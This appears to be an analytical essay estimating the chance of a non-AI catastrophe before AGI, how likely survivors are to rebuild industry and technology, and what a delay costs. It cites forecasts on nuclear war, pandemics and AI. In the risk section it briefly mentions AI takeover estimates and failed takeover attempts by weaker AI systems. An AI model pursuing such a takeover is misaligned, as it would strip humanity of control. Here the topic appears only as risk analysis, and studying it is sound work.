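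The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its standing panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance each of 2039 or earlier and 2065 or later. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. People often quote the 2050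 figure without mentioning the assumption.

Different definitions explain some of the gap between the forecasts. The institute's definition requires a product on sale at a reasonable price and a majority of panellists to agree that it qualifies. But Hassabis has the most demanding definition of the three and one of the earliest dates, so most of the disagreement must be about how fast AI is improving. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the leading labs' methods, shares Hassabis's definition but expects no AGI this decade. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he sides with the slower forecast that Hassabis gave in January.

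Lab leaders may predict AGI too early. They see unreleased models, but they also have products to sell, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. The panel may underestimate the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

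Someone unsure between these dates should average the resulting values of c. At 0.5% a year, equal credence in waits of three and 25 years gives a c of 6.6%, almost all of it from the longer wait. The dates should assume that nothing goes badly wrong before AGI, as forecasters sometimes say theirs do. *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in a 2023 interview Legg expected AGI provided nothing "crazy", such as a nuclear war, happened first.

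### The annual rate

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance of a disaster killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates of 20% by 2100 among specialists and 9% among superforecasters, or about 0.29% and 0.12% a year. These totals include disasters caused by AGI, which belong in *a*, the risk from AI, so including them in *c* would count them twice. It is safer to estimate the rate cause by cause.

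**Nuclear war.** The tournament's specialists put the annual chance of a nuclear war on that scale at 0.11% to 0.12%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.05% to 0.06%. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) converted their forecasts to these annual rates. It also reports a larger study, which asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.26% and 0.05% a year.

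The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, eighty times the threshold in the later study, so wars that large should be much rarer, yet the two annual rates are about the same. The two groups answered two years apart and were not identical, but the size of the war seems to have made little difference to their estimates.

The rate also changes with events. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. Participants in Williams and colleagues' study thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

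**Engineered pandemics.** The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 10% of people by 2100 at 0.8%, or roughly 0.01% a year. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives a median of 3% for the biorisk experts, or about 0.04% a year. Newer surveys use a far lower death threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to take until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

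A later trial gives some reason to doubt that the higher figure now applies. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had the language models of summer 2025. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 77 forecasters beforehand, whose median prediction was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed. When the forecasters learned the result, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The models in the trial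 are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model instead of a survey and reaches a similar range. If AI helped many more science students to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic, or only about one person in 4,000 worldwide.

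**AI short of AGI.** The newest forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from a survey in May and June 2026. They concern an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

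Most of the risk in the institute's rapid scenario doesn't belong in c, because AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 in that scenario, and any later catastrophe would come after AGI. The slow scenario is a better guide to disasters before AGI, and its risk of 1% by 2050 is about 0.04% a year. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A successful takeover belongs in a, but a failed attempt by weaker systems would belong in c if it did enough damage to set technology back.

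Some much higher figures for AI use a broader definition of catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, which is over 4% a year. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (which a single hurricane can cost) or severe intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI or mass harm "that could kill millions", although a purely financial loss would also count.

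Adding the annual risks from the three causes at the 10% threshold gives a total of about 0.1% with the superforecasters' figures for war and pandemics, and 0.2% with the specialists'. At these rates, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 2.5% to 4.9% over 25 years and 0.3% to 0.6% over three years.

### Disasters that would delay AGI by decades

Some disasters on that scale would not delay AGI for long, and the death toll is a poor guide to the length of the delay. Covid-19 killed millions of people while AI kept advancing. To delay AGI by decades, a disaster would have to do lasting damage to what AI development needs, such as chip factories, reliable electricity, trained people and an economy rich enough to pay for them.

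A catastrophe's effect on AI development would depend heavily on where it struck. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues divided the risk of nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly among five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A war between India and Pakistan could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the leading AI companies largely intact, while a war between China and the United States would hit the two countries furthest ahead in AI.

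A smaller war that killed far less than a tenth of humanity could also delay AI. The median expert in the same study gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so losing its factories would slow AI everywhere. But other countries could probably replace them within years, and much the same governments and companies would then build AGI. This mild setback would cause little of the social change that could make b, the later risk from AI, differ from a.

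The forecasters estimated deaths, not delays, so any figure for the share of catastrophes that would cause decades of delay is a guess. If the share is one half, the annual rate falls to between 0.05% and 0.1%, and c for the severe kind of setback is roughly 1% to 2.5% over 25 years and 0.15% to 0.3% over three. Both ranges are well below the 10% in the earlier cases. Removing one percentage point of setback risk is worth as much as before, because c doesn't appear in that formula, but the total risk would be too small to reduce by five points.

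### A much lower estimate

Vasco Grilo, who has written quantitative analyses of catastrophic risks, thinks even these rates overstate the danger to the long-term future. He puts the annual chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about six in a trillion. The tournament superforecasters' 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 is about one in 100,000 a year, roughly 1.6 million times Grilo's figure. His annual extinction estimates are 2.20 × 10⁻¹⁴ for asteroids and comets and 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ for supervolcanoes. His starting estimates for wars and terrorist attacks, based on more general considerations, are 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4.35 × 10⁻¹⁵. All his estimates exclude disasters involving transformative AI.

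These are probabilities of extinction, so they can't simply replace the rates in the table. A war could destroy the industrial economies of several continents and still leave a billion people alive. Grilo also thinks disasters that could cause a global collapse are very unlikely, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

A researcher who builds models of repeated collapse replied that he was highly sceptical of point estimates for events about which there is virtually no information. He would rather let people enter their own probabilities and argue about those. Grilo answered that, even with uncertainty, the true risk is unlikely to be much higher than the average estimate if that average is right. If the average is one in ten billion, there can't be more than a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds one in a billion, because a larger chance would by itself raise the average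 above one in ten billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but to hold an average that low, one has to be almost certain that every higher estimate, including the superforecasters', is wrong. Someone who gives Grilo's analysis of nuclear extinction 99% credence and the superforecasters' estimate 1% would have an average of about one in ten million a year, 16,000 times Grilo's figure of about six in a trillion.

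Forecasters disagree too much to justify that much certainty. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recounts that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times their lowest, 0.000000005%. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave closer estimates of the outbreak risk in 2028, but the middle half still ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The medians behind c are similarly uncertain. They are reasonable starting points, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

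### If AGI is only a few years away

Short timelines make a catastrophe before AGI less likely, but by much less than the shorter wait alone suggests, because AI could also raise the annual risk. At a constant rate, cutting the wait from 25 years to three reduces c by nearly nine-tenths. The rate would have to rise about eightfold to cancel this out. The largest increases in the forecasts are smaller. Fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and AI with expert virology skills would make a large human-caused epidemic five times as likely. If AI raised the whole annual rate fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, c over three years would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%, still less than the 2.5% for 25 years at the lower rate.

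A race to build AGI could make a major catastrophe more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that such a race threatens nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to locate an enemy's warheads, missiles and submarines, a country might hope to destroy them first, and every nuclear power would have to plan for that. A race would also leave less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that AI could threaten the command and control of nuclear weapons, and that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing nuclear risk. They have nothing comparable for AI more advanced than people.

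The nuclear experts were less worried about ballistic missile submarines becoming easier to detect. When Williams and colleagues asked how this would change the risk, the median participant did not change their forecast. But the question did not include a race for AGI or an enemy that expected to fall permanently behind.

Such an enemy might start a preventive war. This danger does not fit the formula for c because it comes from the approach of AGI rather than the passing of years, so it is present whether AGI is three years away or 25. Suppose, for illustration, that the final approach carries a 2% chance of a war that causes a setback, on top of a background rate of 0.1% a year. Then c is 4.4% if AGI is 25 years away and 2.3% if it is three years away, and in the shorter case about 2 of those 2.3 percentage points come from the final approach.

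## Would the survivors regain today's technology?

The four cases assumed that after a setback, the survivors' descendants would have a 95% chance, r, of eventually reaching AGI. That requires some people to survive, their descendants to rebuild industry, and the rebuilt society to advance to today's technology and somewhat beyond it. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a forum discussion of how much value other catastrophes might destroy, treats the difficulty of recovering and the difficulty of flourishing afterwards as separate problems. The distinction matters because most of the optimistic research is about survival and early industry, while AGI needs computer chips.

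In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of recovering from a collapse of civilisation at 95% or more with the natural resources that remain today, and below 90% if people had already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. In 2025 he put it well above 95% even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people, leaving about eight million. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the book, gives some of the reasons. If 99% of people died, the 80 million survivors would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines, buildings and written knowledge that nobody had then. Some would also know how to farm, and others might be engineers or chemists.

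### Would anyone survive?

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who contributed to MacAskill's book, wrote a forum post on whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within a generation. She considers catastrophes of three sizes, the mildest of which kills half of humanity without damaging the climate, roads or power lines. In that case, she and most of the experts she consulted expected food, water and power systems to keep running in at least some regions. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology, was among those who thought a general collapse likely even at that death toll. Rodriguez doubts that a collapse would cause extinction. She argues that leftover supplies would keep some people alive for between one and ten years, long enough to learn to farm, and that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers.

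In her second scenario, a catastrophe kills 90% of people, destroys infrastructure and cools the climate. In the third, 99.99% of people die, leaving 800,000 survivors, and she still thinks extinction is fairly unlikely. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Rodriguez's main reason is that the survivors would be scattered, and humanity would die out only if every group did. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. That chance rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and to 92% with eight groups of a million. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups that large would almost certainly die out.

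The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, as she acknowledges. Even a 1% chance of something that would kill every group, such as an inescapable pathogen, would make the chance of extinction at least 1%, about thirty times the estimated 1 in 3,000. Still, few disasters would be equally bad everywhere.

Nuclear winter comes closer than most catastrophes to preventing a recovery. If firestorms in cities carried enough soot into the stratosphere, it would block sunlight around the world. Temperatures would start to fall within weeks and reach their lowest two or three years later, according to the climate models reviewed in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026). In simulations by Shi and colleagues (2025), annual maize production fell by 7% after a regional war that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, and by 80% after a global war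 that put 150 million tonnes there. Production took 7 to 12 years to recover, but the world stores only about nine months' worth of food. Farms would also run short of fertiliser and pesticides as industry and trade broke down. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimate that this shortage could cut production by up to 70%, with some of that loss adding to the losses from the cold.

Researchers disagree widely about how many people would starve. Rodriguez once estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.5 billion. She later thought that if the nuclear winter research is biased, it probably overstates the cold. Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine country by country, assuming that food trade would stop and that people would adapt very little. Rivers and colleagues (2024) found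 that continued trade and new food sources might prevent most or even all of the deaths. The biggest unknown is how much soot modern cities would produce. Jehn reports that estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to its being guaranteed. Jehn also reports that a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which expects milder effects, has not made its data and code easy for others to check.

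This dispute matters much more for how many people would die than for whether anyone would survive. Even 7.5 billion deaths would have left about 200 million people alive in 2019, when Rodriguez made her estimate. The worst of the cold would pass within about a decade.

Many of the survivors would probably be in the Southern Hemisphere. Boyd and Wilson (2023) looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter and found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. Australia and New Zealand also have universities, ports and power stations, so they might keep some industry going. But both import machinery and fuel. Jehn lists one study of how an island nation would farm without imported fuel and another of how New Zealand would lose access to medicines if trade collapsed.

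### What past disasters can tell us

The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima and destroyed or damaged about 90% of its buildings. Trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the population was back to its old level within a decade. In an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez said she found the speed of this recovery astonishing. But the rest of Japan could still send Hiroshima food, engineers and spare parts, whereas after a global collapse there might be no outside region able to help.

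Rome recovered much more slowly. It was the first city to pass a million inhabitants, shrank dramatically in the fifth century, and didn't regain its peak population until the 1930s. This is a poor guide to how long civilisation as a whole would take to recover, because progress continued elsewhere, and the eastern half of the empire outlasted the western half by nearly a thousand years. It is more worrying that Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete until 1824, although they could still study the Pantheon and the Colosseum.

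The Black Death comes closest in death toll. It killed between a quarter and half of Europeans, and the population took about two centuries to recover, but it did little lasting damage to Europe's technology. A Happier World puts the global toll at around a tenth of the population, well below the 17% to 45% that Beckstead cites. Either way, the plague left fields, animals and tools intact, and most Europeans were farmers who didn't depend on electricity or imported fertiliser. A modern city that lost half its people and all its electricity would be in a very different position.

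*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris et al., 2024) combined radiocarbon data from 16 archaeological studies covering the last 30,000 years. It used the amount of dated material as a rough measure of population, and looked for periods when this fell below the long-term trend. Most of these downturns lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest about 2,000. Populations that had been through more downturns tended to recover faster, which is discouraging for an industrial civilisation that has never been through one. These populations were also hunters and early farmers, who had to regain only their numbers and did not have to rebuild industry.

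### How long it might take to rebuild industry

Farming took roughly 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. Wand and Hoyer (2024), in *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, studied 23 regions in Seshat, a large database of past societies, and found that a region typically took about 2,500 years to grow from a simple society into a complex pre-industrial one. The move from farm work to industry took the richest countries about 500 years. Together, these stages take about 5,000 years from hunting and gathering to a modern economy, if each begins promptly after the one before. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialised, while survivors of a global collapse would have only the remains of such countries.

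In a draft on technological stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020 and released in 2022, Rodriguez tried to estimate how much those remains would help. She assumes that the survivors lose both industry and farming, and that farming returns within years wherever the climate is suitable. Industrialisation then arrives at random, after 10,000 years on average in her main estimate and 90,000 in her pessimistic one. For the pessimistic estimate, she assumes that the British industrial revolution was lucky, and that only one in ten reruns of history would have produced it so soon. She then estimates how much faster or slower the second industrialisation would be because of each way it differs from the first.

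| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialisation. It would then take 100 to 3,700 years in Rodriguez's main estimate and 1,000 to 33,000 in her pessimistic one. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls her estimate of that factor very speculative. Without it, recovery would be between 0.5 and 9 times as fast as the first industrialisation, so it might be slower.

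She turns these times into a probability by estimating the chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster would end humanity first. The genus *Homo* has survived so long that the annual risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000. At that rate, she calculates, humanity has a 97% to 99.99% chance of lasting until it recovers. The track record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a much weaker upper limit of one in 14,000 a year. With that limit, her lowest figure falls to 32%, but it should be about 9%, the chance of surviving 33,000 years at that risk.

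The 97% is the chance that survivors would rebuild industry before a natural disaster wiped them out, assuming they would eventually rebuild it if they had enough time. Under that assumption, the length of the wait matters surprisingly little. Suppose that industrialisation takes 90,000 years on average and that the survivors gain nothing from books, relics or institutions. With a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, the probability that industry comes first is still 870,000/(870,000 + 90,000), or about 91%. Human-made dangers during the wait could lower this probability, as could anything that permanently blocks industry.

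When Rodriguez released the draft, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong and that she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, though she gave no new figure. Her main reason was that extreme climate change could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years, so the survivors couldn't wait for the problem to pass, as they could after a nuclear winter.

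Some of her readers thought she was too pessimistic. One argued that survivors could match ancient Athens within about a century and industrialise within another. In this reader's view, invention was the slow part the first time, and ancient governments had no idea that aircraft or cannons were possible, while survivors would know what to aim for and have examples and diagrams.

### Was the industrial revolution bound to happen?

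Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it would begin again in a suitable climate. Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain. This may mean that it required rare conditions, but by the eighteenth century trade and travel connected so much of the world that the first industrial revolution would have spread before a second could begin.

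Some historians think other societies came close to an industrial revolution before Britain. Eric Jones argues that China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had the beginnings of one, with blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and a surge in iron production. Others make a similar case for the Roman Empire. Neither boom lasted, perhaps because both societies were unlucky or because they lacked something that Britain had.

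David Christian and Joel Mokyr, two scholars Beckstead consulted, disagree about whether industrialisation was close to inevitable. Christian thinks some form of it was. He compares four parts of the world that had little contact for most of history (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific) and believes they developed along similar paths at different speeds, though he warned Beckstead that historians often distrust claims of inevitability. Mokyr considers a particular scientific culture essential. That culture was unusual because its members ran experiments, questioned authority, looked for laws behind natural events, and wanted to put their discoveries to practical use.

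Even if Mokyr is right, the survivors would start ahead of medieval Europe, because they would only have to keep alive the culture he describes or relearn it from books. Rodriguez thinks plenty of books would survive. She counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate.

Books pass on skills less well. Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge, compares teaching to photocopying because most pupils end up less skilled than their teacher. A large population contains enough exceptional pupils to make up for this, but a small one can lose skills over the generations. People on one island in the Vanuatu archipelago forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck there. Even a complete design may not be enough. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez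 recalls a Cold War case in which spies obtained missile blueprints but their country couldn't build the missile.

Nineteenth-century Japan is an encouraging example. After long resisting foreign technology, it sent observers to Europe, took machines home to pull apart, and modernised very quickly. Survivors of a global collapse could not visit working factories and talk to the people who ran them, as Japan's observers could. But only one group of survivors would need to succeed, and others would then have a strong motive to copy it.

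### Coal, phosphorus and scrap metal

Survivors would have to industrialise again with the resources that remained. Making steel, bricks and cement takes a great deal of heat, and Britain got much of it from easily reached coal during the first industrial revolution. Miners have since taken much of the easiest coal, and survivors wouldn't have the machinery to dig the rest from deep underground. They could burn charcoal instead, but making it takes a lot of forest, and they might need much of that land for food. In his essay *Out of the Ashes*, Dartnell concludes that industrialising without coal "would be, at a minimum, very difficult".

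Rodriguez, whose work he supervised, agrees that the problem is real but thinks enough coal remains. The North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as Great Britain did in 1850. Its coal lies close to the surface, so people could reach it without advanced technology. She also points to Brazil, which makes large amounts of charcoal. Her argument holds for a collapse that comes soon. If mining continues for many more decades, or if civilisation collapses several times, the surface coal may be gone. MacAskill's figures imply that losing the easily accessible fossil fuels would at least double the chance of never recovering, from 5% or less to more than 10%.

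Expensive fuel might prevent the survivors from recovering rather than just slow them down. One of Rodriguez's readers pointed out that a society becomes richer only if its economy grows faster than its population. If energy and minerals cost too much, each gain in output might only feed more people and leave nothing to invest in machines. The society could then stay poor indefinitely.

Phosphorus, an essential ingredient of fertiliser, raises a similar worry. People have already used most of the bird droppings that once supplied it, and modern farms depend on phosphate rock. Much of the phosphorus spread on fields washes into lakes and oceans, where it is very hard to recover. A researcher who models repeated collapse used estimates that the reserves would last 260 to 1,390 years at the present rate. Assuming each later civilisation would draw on them for 100 to 200 years, he or she concluded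 that they could support perhaps 2 to 14 more civilisations. The bottom of that range should be a little lower, since dividing the smallest reserve by the longest period gives 1.3, but one recovery still looks feasible. Survivors could also begin with manure and crushed bones, since farmers fed themselves for thousands of years without phosphate mines. They would need the rock later, to support a large industrial population.

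Survivors would have easier access to metal than their ancestors did, because they could melt down the enormous quantities of refined steel and other metals in cities instead of finding and smelting ore. Salvaged parts would also save time. Toolmakers needed 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to produce the first precise metal screws, but a survivor who found a good one could use it to cut many more. Scrap wouldn't replace everything, though. Vulcanised rubber, for example, can't be melted and remoulded, so survivors would need fresh rubber from the tropics.

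Burning fossil fuels before a collapse could also make recovery harder. MacAskill and Rodriguez considered a "double catastrophe", in which rival great powers burn huge amounts of fossil fuel during an arms race and then destroy each other in a war. The survivors would have a hotter climate, less coal, and no technology to remove carbon from the air. Rodriguez didn't know how likely this was, but she found it more plausible than most of the other scenarios she had tried to construct for a permanent failure to recover.

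### From steam engines to computer chips

Most of Rodriguez's evidence about rebuilding concerns fairly simple technology, such as kilns, metalworking, basic chemistry and generators. Some of her examples are impressive, but they relied on parts that a functioning industry had made. Prisoners in the Second World War built radios from cigarette-pack lining, razor blades and pencils, and civilians in the Bosnian war made floating generators from car alternators. Several readers of her draft couldn't tell what she meant by recovery, and one took it to mean something like the technology of 1945, which would still be a long way from AGI.

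Making modern chips takes extremely precise machines, very pure materials and thousands of specialised suppliers. Wiblin said in the interview that even with a preserved laptop to study, survivors would need a long time to build a population and industrial base large enough to manufacture new ones. He also suggested that solar panels and nuclear power might require such a large population that a smaller society could never produce them and would stay dependent on coal.

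A small population probably wouldn't permanently prevent survivors from regaining today's technology. If a population that had lost 90% of its members grew at 2.2% a year, the fastest rate in history, it would recover its old size in about a century. At about 1% a year, recovery would take around 240 years, or about 1,200 years after a loss of 99.999%. These figures assume that the land can feed everyone again. If a hotter climate or a shortage of fertiliser kept the population permanently smaller, the specialised industries might never return.

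Beckstead worries more about the loss of science. He suggests that sustained progress may need many experienced scientists, students who learn directly from them, inventors who can apply the results, and institutions to support them all. Only a few regions are strong in innovative science, and a catastrophe that hit them hardest might stall progress for decades or slow it to a pre-industrial pace. Still, a society that had already rebuilt factories, electricity and universities would have overcome most of these difficulties, and it could read about transistors and computers before building them. Survivors who had rebuilt industry therefore look more likely to regain today's technology than survivors of a collapse look to rebuild industry. Whether they would then want to build AGI would depend on their values.

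### A reasonable range

The chance of recovery depends heavily on how much of the industrial world survives. The figures below are rough judgements based on this evidence. The last column is the product of the other three and excludes any dangers that people create during the delay.

| Situation after the catastrophe | Some people survive | They rebuild or keep industry | They regain and pass today's technology | All three |
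|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry keeps running in some countries | Nearly 100% | 99% or more | 99% or more | 98% or more |
| Industry collapses everywhere, but surface coal and a farmable climate remain | 99% or more | 90–97% | 95–99% | 85–96% |
| Industry collapses everywhere, and coal is scarce or the climate badly damaged | 99% or more | 75–90% | 90–98% | 67–88% |

A disaster that killed 10% or 20% of humanity would probably belong in the top row, and such disasters are presumably much more common than a global collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of setbacks belong in the top row, with a 99% chance of recovery, 15% in the middle row, with a 90% chance, and 5% in the bottom row, with a 78% chance. The average chance of recovery is then 96.6%, slightly better than the 95% in the four cases. If the later society does as well as the present one in every other way, L is about 3.4%,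 which is small but still above the 2% at which survivable nuclear wars and engineered pandemics would matter as much for the long-term future as those that cause extinction.

Evidence about whether industry would keep running anywhere would change these estimates most. If a few countries kept their electricity, machine tools and trained engineers, they could teach everyone else, as industrial countries once taught Japan and China, and the survivors wouldn't have to repeat the industrial revolution from books. The next most important questions are how much surface coal will be left and how hot the planet could become, because too little coal or too much heat could block recovery permanently. Whether rebuilding takes 500 years or 5,000 matters much less, at least as far as natural disasters are concerned. Researchers know more about the climate after a nuclear war than about whether distant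 countries could keep their industries going, and Jehn says the question of how those countries would maintain trade and cooperation is almost completely unexplored.

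## Does a catastrophe pause the dangerous period or lengthen it?

Survivors who could regain today's technology might still destroy themselves before they reached AGI. The estimates of recovery left this danger out, so r should be somewhat lower than they imply. How much lower depends on whether the catastrophe pauses the dangerous period or lengthens it. In a pause, development stops, little threatens humanity in the meantime, and later generations face the same dangers that lay ahead before the catastrophe. The period lengthens if the weapons remain while progress towards safety stalls.

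In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which he called step risks. A state risk builds up with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. For example, every year in which countries keep nuclear arsenals carries some chance of nuclear war. A transition risk comes from moving into a new condition, such as a world with AGI, and humanity faces it once, whenever the move happens.

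Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time, while the operation concentrates a large risk into a single day. If the hospital postpones the operation by a year, the patient has to survive another year of heart disease and then face the surgery anyway. The delay helps only if the surgeons improve enough in that year to offset the extra year of risk.

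### What the extra years cost

Suppose existential risk from everything except AGI is 0.1% a year, the present-day rate that *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses in a simulation. The cumulative risk would be about 2% over 20 extra years (1 − 0.999²⁰) and about 18% over 200.

If the risk from AI without a setback, a, is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of getting through safely. After a 20-year delay, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving to build AGI. If the later risk from AI is b, its overall chance is 0.98 × (1−b), which is better than 90% only if b is below about 8.2%. After a 200-year delay, the chance of surviving to build AGI is 82%, so the overall chance would be below 90% even if AGI were perfectly safe.

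| Length of delay | Risk added at 0.1% a year | AI risk must fall from 10% to below | AI risk must fall from 50% to below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 9.5% | 49.7% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 8.2% | 49.0% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 5.4% | 47.4% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 0.5% | 44.7% |
| 200 years | 18.1% | impossible | 38.9% |
| 500 years | 39.4% | impossible | 17.5% |

If AI risk is 10%, a delay can raise the expected value of the long-term future only if it lasts no longer than about 105 years. At 50% risk, the limit is nearly 700 years. The limits in the table are calculated as if the survivors were certain to recover, so the real limits are shorter.

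These figures also depend heavily on the assumed risk of 0.1% a year, which matches a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens together a 0.084% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about 0.001% a year. At that rate, a 200-year delay would add only 0.2%, and AI risk would have to fall only from 10% to 9.8% to make up for it. Their forecasts did not cover other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, and they concerned a world that had not just been through a disaster. But the two rates differ a hundredfold, and at 0.1% a year the same delay would add about 18%, which is more than the entire AI risk.

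The lost time itself hardly matters on this view of the long-term future. Bostrom argues that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last so long. If the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, starting 200 years late loses 0.00002% of that value. The 18% risk in the table is about 900,000 times as large. A delay therefore barely lowers k, the relative value of a successful later future, unless it also changes the kind of future people build.

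For people alive now, the lost time matters a great deal. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to make cures for ageing and disease possible. At that rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in twenty years.

### How long AGI would be delayed

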